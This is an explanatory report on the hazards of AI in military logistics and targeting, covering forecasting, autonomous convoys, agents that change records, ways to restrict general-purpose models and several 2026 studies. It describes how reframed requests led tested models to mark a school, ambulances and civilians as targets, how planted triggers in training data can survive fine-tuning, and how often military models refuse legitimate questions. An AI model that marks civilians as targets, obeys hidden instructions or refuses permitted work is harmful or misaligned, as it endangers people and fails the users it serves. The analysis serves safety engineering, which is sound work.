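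The harm from a wrong forecast also depends on the size of the reserve. ExecutiveGov's *DLA Troop Support Teams Pitch AI, Digital Workforce Concepts* describes a shift towards "just enough" logistics based on predictive analytics. If that means smaller stocks, a demand forecast 20 per cent too low could stop a unit that would previously have drawn on its reserve. DLA's director, Lieutenant General Mark Simerly, wants supplies in position before a battle begins. This protects units from late deliveries, but a wrong forecast could leave the supplies in the wrong place.

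### Trucks and ammunition

An autonomous resupply truck can hit or crush people like any other heavy vehicle. In one common design, a soldier drives the first truck and several driverless trucks follow. If a truck is following 20 metres behind the leader at 50 km/h and the signal that the leader is braking arrives a second late, the truck travels about 14 metres during the delay. Independent radar braking would reduce this hazard, as with the supply truck in dust, whether narrow or general AI steers.

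Driverless trucks can also save lives by keeping drivers away from attacks as well as crashes. A US Army study estimated one casualty for every 24 fuel convoys in Afghanistan in 2007. GAO left uncrewed weapon systems out of its maintenance audit, so its findings don't show how reliable such trucks are.

Small clerical errors are more dangerous when they involve ammunition. The required distance between a large stack of explosives and the nearest buildings generally grows with the cube root of the explosive weight. If software reads a weight in kilograms as pounds, it treats the stack as less than half its actual weight. The calculated distance is then about 23 per cent too short, for example 384 metres instead of 500. The error would go unnoticed unless someone checked the calculation or the stack exploded.

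A wrong weapon can also look like the right one. In August 2007 an American crew mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The Air Force did not notice for about 36 hours, because several teams had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads. No AI was involved, and a simple scanner that compared each missile with the order might have prevented the mistake.

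### Part numbers, units and stock records

General-purpose models can do many of the same jobs through language. A mechanic might ask an assistant to summarise a manual, a clerk might have it draft an order, and an agent might correct the stock records itself. Some of GenAI.mil's roughly two million users probably do such work with it already.

The errors can be very hard to see. In 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet and the captain was sucked halfway through the opening, though he survived. A maintenance manager had fitted 84 bolts that were slightly too thin, using part number A211-8C instead of A211-8D. If a language model made the same mistake in a draft order, the entry would look as plausible as a correct one. Mistakes with units can be similarly hard to spot. In 1983 an Air Canada airliner ran out of fuel in flight because staff had confused pounds with kilograms.

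Ordinary software can catch some of these errors. It can reject a part number that isn't in the catalogue, but "A211-8C" would pass because that bolt exists. A better check compares the number with a list of parts approved for that place on that aircraft. This check works for orders but not for a summary of a manual. Wood and colleagues warn that language models may omit or change key terms when they handle policy documents. In a repair manual, changing "replace both bolts" to "replace the bolts if worn" could put a damaged part back in service. An assistant that displays the original page avoids this risk, though it saves the mechanic less time.

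Agents that change records on their own can do damage faster. In March 2026 DLA was still exploring AI "digital employees", according to *DLA's Adarryl Roberts Discusses AI/ML in Agency's Digital Transformation* (Collins, 2026). By September nearly 200 bots with agentic AI were running autonomously there, according to *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026). The two articles may not describe the same tools, so the growth may have been less sudden than it looks.

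Suppose 200 agents each changed 500 records a day and got one change in 1,000 wrong. Together they would create 100 wrong records a day. If staff discovered the problem after a month, they would have about 3,000 records to find and repair. By then, other staff would have ordered parts based on some of those records, and a demand forecast would have used the false stock figures. DLA handles roughly 13 billion transactions, so even one error in a million would mean 13,000 errors.

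Concern about language models in supply work is based on how the models behave elsewhere and on accidents that people caused without them, rather than on error rates measured at a depot. Those rates cannot be worked out from the number of bots at DLA or from GAO's maintenance audit. DLA could measure them by giving its agents old orders with known answers, including some with part numbers that differ by one letter.

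### Which features raise the hazard

The label "logistics" is a poor guide to how severe a hazard is, because it covers both clothing and explosives, but it can still influence how much scrutiny a project gets. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) describes an Australian method under which larger programmes are asked for a formal legal and ethical assurance plan only if their assessed ethical risk is above a threshold. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a team that assumes support work is harmless may rate the risk too low and never do the analysis that would correct the rating.

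Three features are more informative: whether staff can reverse an error, how long it stays hidden, and whether an independent check remains. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the invented examples above.

| Use | Can staff reverse an error? | When would they notice? | Remaining check | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order for office supplies | Yes | On delivery | Clerk | Low |
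| Engine forecast added to inspections | Usually | At the next inspection | Inspection | Low to moderate |
| Agent that changes stock records | Only with a log of old values | Days to months | Stock count | Moderate |
| Demand forecast for a part that takes years to make | No, once a war starts | When the shelves are empty | Reserve stock | High for the mission |
| Engine forecast instead of inspections | No, once an engine fails in flight | After several failures | None | High |
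| Resupply truck among soldiers | No | At once | Independent brakes | High without the brakes |

The two engine forecasts could use the same model and sensors, and they differ only in whether mechanics still inspect the engines. This supports the view that use and organisation matter more than the kind of AI, although the kind of AI still affects which checks are possible. An engineer can monitor the average reading of a narrow forecasting model with a few lines of code, but no single number would show that an assistant has started to leave out conditions stated in repair manuals.

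Armed forces can keep some inspections and end the rest. In the invented fleet, mechanics could continue to inspect a random tenth of the engines on the old schedule. They would find about 1.8 faults a year, so after the bad update they would wait between six and seven months, on average, for the first fault that the model had missed. That is too slow to be the only safeguard against a sensor update, which the fleet average would reveal in a day. But the inspections could also find faults that the sensors were never able to detect and that would not change the fleet average.

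## Does restricting a general model to one task remove its hazards?

An army can restrict a general-purpose model to one job, such as drafting orders for aircraft parts. If this made the model equivalent to a narrow system, engineers could list the ways it fails and bound how often each failure occurs. The case against general-purpose models would then apply mainly to unrestricted ones.

### Five ways to narrow a model

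The table shows what each kind of restriction would do to a parts assistant.

| Restriction | Removes or reduces | Leaves in place | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on military documents | Misread jargon | Invented part numbers; patterns planted in the original training data | Errors copied from the new documents |
| Closed device with no network | Leaks to a supplier; unannounced updates; lost connections | Invented part numbers; hidden instructions in files that users load | Old faults that nobody repairs; errors that no central log records |
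| Fewer sources and tools | Most hidden instructions from outsiders; actions beyond the job | Misreadings of approved documents | Dependence on documents that may be out of date |
| Fixed output format | Errors buried in long texts; outputs nobody foresaw | Wrong choices among the permitted outputs | Lost warnings and caveats |
| Limits on use, in a contract or built into the model | Some dangerous requests | Errors in permitted uses | Refusals of legitimate requests |

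Ordinary software outside the model can make some answers impossible, which further training can't do. Suppose the ordering software accepts only a form with one of five approved part numbers and a quantity from 1 to 20. An engineer can then work out the harm from each of the 100 possible orders. A hidden instruction in a repair manual could still change the order, but only to one of the other 99. The drawback is that the model can't use the form to warn that the manual is unclear.

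A closed device keeps the model's version fixed, so earlier test results still apply. It also slows repairs. If an army has 10,000 laptops with a faulty model and corrects half of the remaining ones each month, 1,250 will still have the fault after three months.

Developers often combine restrictions. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a simulated checkpoint guarded by drones and ground robots. Small language models run on a local computer and look up information before they respond, and another language model checks the result. Unlike a program that compares part numbers with a list, this checker may share blind spots with the model it checks.

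### The case for military models

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, sells language models that are trained for military users and run without an internet connection. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, argues that general-purpose models suit some military work poorly because they lack specific training in doctrine, military terms and operating environments. He also objects that outsiders can't inspect proprietary models. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the same reporters that he prefers task-specific systems with no network connection and limited autonomy.

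The company's engineers, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), add in *EdgeRunner 20B* that an enemy may destroy a data centre or cut the link to it in wartime, and that security rules keep classified work off public networks. They further trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. They then compared the resulting model with GPT-5, a much larger model that runs in the cloud, on four sets of military questions, with the models set to three levels of reasoning.

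EdgeRunner's model did significantly better than GPT-5 in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven. That is a good result for a model that fits on a laptop, but the models may still differ in those seven. On the cyber test at the medium setting, for example, EdgeRunner's model made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, but the test had only 142 questions, too few to show whether the gap was real. One of the two comparisons in which GPT-5 did better was in combat medicine, where a wrong answer could kill. EdgeRunner's model made about 69 per cent more errors on that test at the highest setting.

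The questions are private, though American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. Another language model graded the answers. The company publishes errors only relative to GPT-5, so a safety engineer can't tell from these figures how often the model gives a medic a wrong answer.

A newer model, built with the US Army's AI integration centre, cut error rates by up to 37 per cent on six Army tests, according to EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*. The 37 per cent figure is the largest reduction on any one test, not the average.

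Saltsman also told reporters that AI was wrong about the school at Minab because it was not constantly trained on the latest military data. No public evidence shows that a model chose the school, and a model trained on the military's outdated database would have learned the error.

### Still general-purpose

The International AI Safety Report considers a specialised model derived from a general-purpose one to be general-purpose too. Like its interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), it classifies a model by the range of tasks it can do, regardless of the purpose it is sold for.

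EdgeRunner's own results support this classification. After the military training, its model did about as well as the original on tests of school science, mathematics and general knowledge, with one significant loss in 18 comparisons. The company presents this as a strength, and it is one for buyers who want a versatile assistant. An earlier version of the product could chat, translate, summarise, transcribe speech and write computer code, according to Military Embedded Systems' *AI assistant for warfighters is now in beta for military users* (2025).

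A model restricted to one task can also retain hazards from its original training data. The AI Now Institute objects that some companies offer models already trained on commercial data to armed forces, rather than models trained only on military data. If someone planted a harmful pattern in the commercial data, the model could learn it, and further training might not remove it.

### Is a refusal a hazard?

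Developers train many commercial models to decline requests that involve violence or weapons. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that these refusals often harm the mission, since soldiers have legitimate questions about both subjects. The study comes from EdgeRunner, which sells the proposed remedy.

US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions, which the team put to 31 public models and three military ones. Refusal rates reached 98.2 per cent, and the most responsive public model, DeepSeek R1, answered only two thirds of the questions. The veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse, so these figures do not measure refusal rates in ordinary military work.

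EdgeRunner trained gpt-oss-20b further on 1.6 million military records, but this barely changed how often the model refused the questions. The original refused 97.0 per cent of them, and EdgeRunner's version refused 96.7 per cent. Other inherited faults could survive further training in the same way, and a buyer would not see them in a test of military knowledge.

In system safety terms, a refusal is a causal factor, and it corresponds to the first type of unsafe control action, in which a needed command is not given. If a medic asks for a drug dose and the model refuses, the medic may lose a few seconds finding a printed card. If there is no card, the patient may die. The hazard is that the medic depends on a model that may not answer. A network failure or a flat battery could cause the same death, and a printed card protects against both of these as well as a refusal.

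Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they can't tell a wrong dose from a right one just by looking at it. This matters because FitzGerald and colleagues found that reducing refusals made the model less accurate. One altered version answered 69.5 per cent of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0 per cent, but its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. In another version, which answered 93 per cent of the questions, those scores fell by about 14 per cent.

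Suppose the original model gets 90 per cent of ordinary questions right, and 20 questions in every 1,000 are of the kind it refuses. A 2 per cent relative loss lowers its accuracy to 88.2 per cent, adding about 18 wrong answers across the other 980 questions. Soldiers also get about 13 extra answers, of which perhaps 12 are right. By this count, the change produces more right answers only if more than about 3 per cent of questions are of the kind the model refuses, so a unit that mostly orders parts may be better off with the refusals.

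FitzGerald and colleagues consider larger losses of accuracy unacceptable. They want developers to build military models without the training that causes these refusals, while keeping other safeguards, such as those against harassment. The study does not test such a model.

Refusals can also prevent harm, for instance if an officer asks for help with an unlawful attack. But engineers can't rely on a safeguard unless they know when it will work, and a refusal that depends on the wording of a request is hard to predict.

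### The Vals AI study

In November 2026 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates models and whose customers include parts of the US government, published a study of whether commercial models identify military targets. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The models came from eight companies, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries Bloomberg's account.

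The study had three main parts. In nearly 400 simulations, models searched drone images of a battlefield resembling Ukraine for military targets. In the second, the models were given synthetic images of civilians before and after strikes, and many kept marking civilians as targets after it was clear that strikes were hurting them. In the third, each model searched satellite images of the area around Minab 32 times for military targets.

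The researchers also repeated requests with a different framing. The table gives the published results for Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Drone images, plain request: responses that marked at least one target | Fable 5.2: 73%; Opus 5.5: 71%; Sonnet 5.5: 36% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 17%; GPT-6 Astra: 6% |
| Drone images, reframed request | Sonnet 5.5: 82% | GPT-6 Astra: 92%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 90% |
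| Minab, plain request: times the model marked the school | Opus 5.5: 22 of 32 | Three models: 0 of 32 each |
| Minab, reframed request | Opus 5.5: 23 of 32 | Three models: 9, 11 and 13 of 32 |

The drone percentages measure the models' willingness to mark targets, not their accuracy, because a marked object could be a tank or an ambulance. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and 14 civilians in a single scene. Several models marked surrendering soldiers, and no automatic filter blocked any request.

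The Minab results do measure an error, since the building was a school. By the 3/n bound, marking the school in none of 32 tries would put an OpenAI model's error rate below about 9 per cent. But the rate was between 28 and 41 per cent when the request was reframed, so the bound held only for the wording used in those 32 tries. The tries also concerned only one place, so they are weak evidence about schools elsewhere.

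The OpenAI models may have avoided the school at first because they recognised it, or because they declined to mark anything. If they declined, their refusals concealed an error that a military version with fewer refusals would reveal. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for such a version, according to documents described in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026). The new framing may also have affected the answers, so only a test of the military version could settle this.

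Results for one version of a model are also a poor guide to the next. According to NDTV, Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from November 2025, picked out a target in 6 per cent of its answers about satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent over the same period. The researchers link Anthropic's change to the company's January 2026 revision of the document that sets out how Claude should behave, but the timing alone doesn't establish the cause.

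Anthropic said the uses in the study broke its rules and that it was building more safeguards, and OpenAI gave a similar response. Anthropic also pointed out that the study assessed image recognition, not performance in a real operation. The researchers left out legal checks, human oversight and current targeting procedures, and they had no access to the model versions companies build for governments.

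General-purpose models are also too slow for most real-time targeting from a drone. The researchers saw a more immediate danger in using them to label combat footage as training data for autonomous weapons, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. If a general-purpose model labelled ambulances as targets, a narrow classifier trained on those labels would learn to do the same. Testing the classifier might not reveal the error if the test labels came from the same model.

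Knowing the law would not necessarily prevent such errors. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules into multiple-choice questions for language models. A model could correctly answer that schools are protected and still fail to recognise one from above.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The company's safety argument is that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred its products from the department's contracts.

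The department also argued on safety grounds, telling a federal appeals court that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The court found the concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also noted that the company could in theory influence a deployed model through updates.

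Both arguments can be right. A model that marks a school as a target is unfit to control a weapon on its own, and so is a model that stops responding halfway through an operation. The dispute over who may set limits on use does not affect how often either failure occurs.

A lawful use can also be unsafe. For example, sending a convoy over an unsurveyed bridge may be lawful. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Google's agreement reportedly includes a clause that its AI should not be used in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives the company no veto over lawful decisions, according to Fudan University. The software would still work if somebody ignored that clause.

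Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that the companies' limits focus on extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons, and so draw attention away from the decision-support tools that already help to select targets.

A California court ruled for Anthropic in August on a designation under a different law, but the appeals court in Washington upheld this designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing. On 18 November, with the exclusion still in force, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

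### When engineers can analyse a restricted model as narrow

Engineers can analyse a system built on a general-purpose model as narrow if the restrictions meet certain conditions. The table compares the parts assistant, which can only fill in the order form, with an offline military chatbot. Both could run on the same model.

| Condition | Parts assistant | Offline chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software limits every output and action | Yes, to 100 possible orders | No, it writes free text |
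| Engineers can test a fair sample of real requests | Yes, from past orders for the five parts | No, users choose the subject |
| The model changes only after new tests | If the army controls updates | If the army controls updates |
| Someone can work without it after a refusal or error | Yes, a clerk with a catalogue | Depends on the user |

The tests should include the same request in many wordings, given the Vals study's findings, and count a refusal as a failure. If 3,000 representative requests then produce no wrong orders and no refusals, the usual upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate applies to the parts assistant much as it would to a classifier.

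A restricted language model still differs from a classifier because an army rarely knows everything in the model's original training data. An attacker could have planted a behaviour there that appears only when a request contains a certain phrase, and all 3,000 tests could fail to trigger it. The engineers' estimate of the assistant's failure rate would then be wrong, but their list of the 100 possible orders would still be complete. They should therefore make sure the worst order on the list is tolerable even if an attacker can trigger it at will.

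Tight restrictions also weaken the reason for using a general-purpose model. If mechanics choose the aircraft and the fault from menus, and the system can only return one of five part numbers, a lookup table could probably replace the model. A language model is useful because mechanics can describe a fault in their own words, but this freedom also makes it harder to collect a representative sample of requests.
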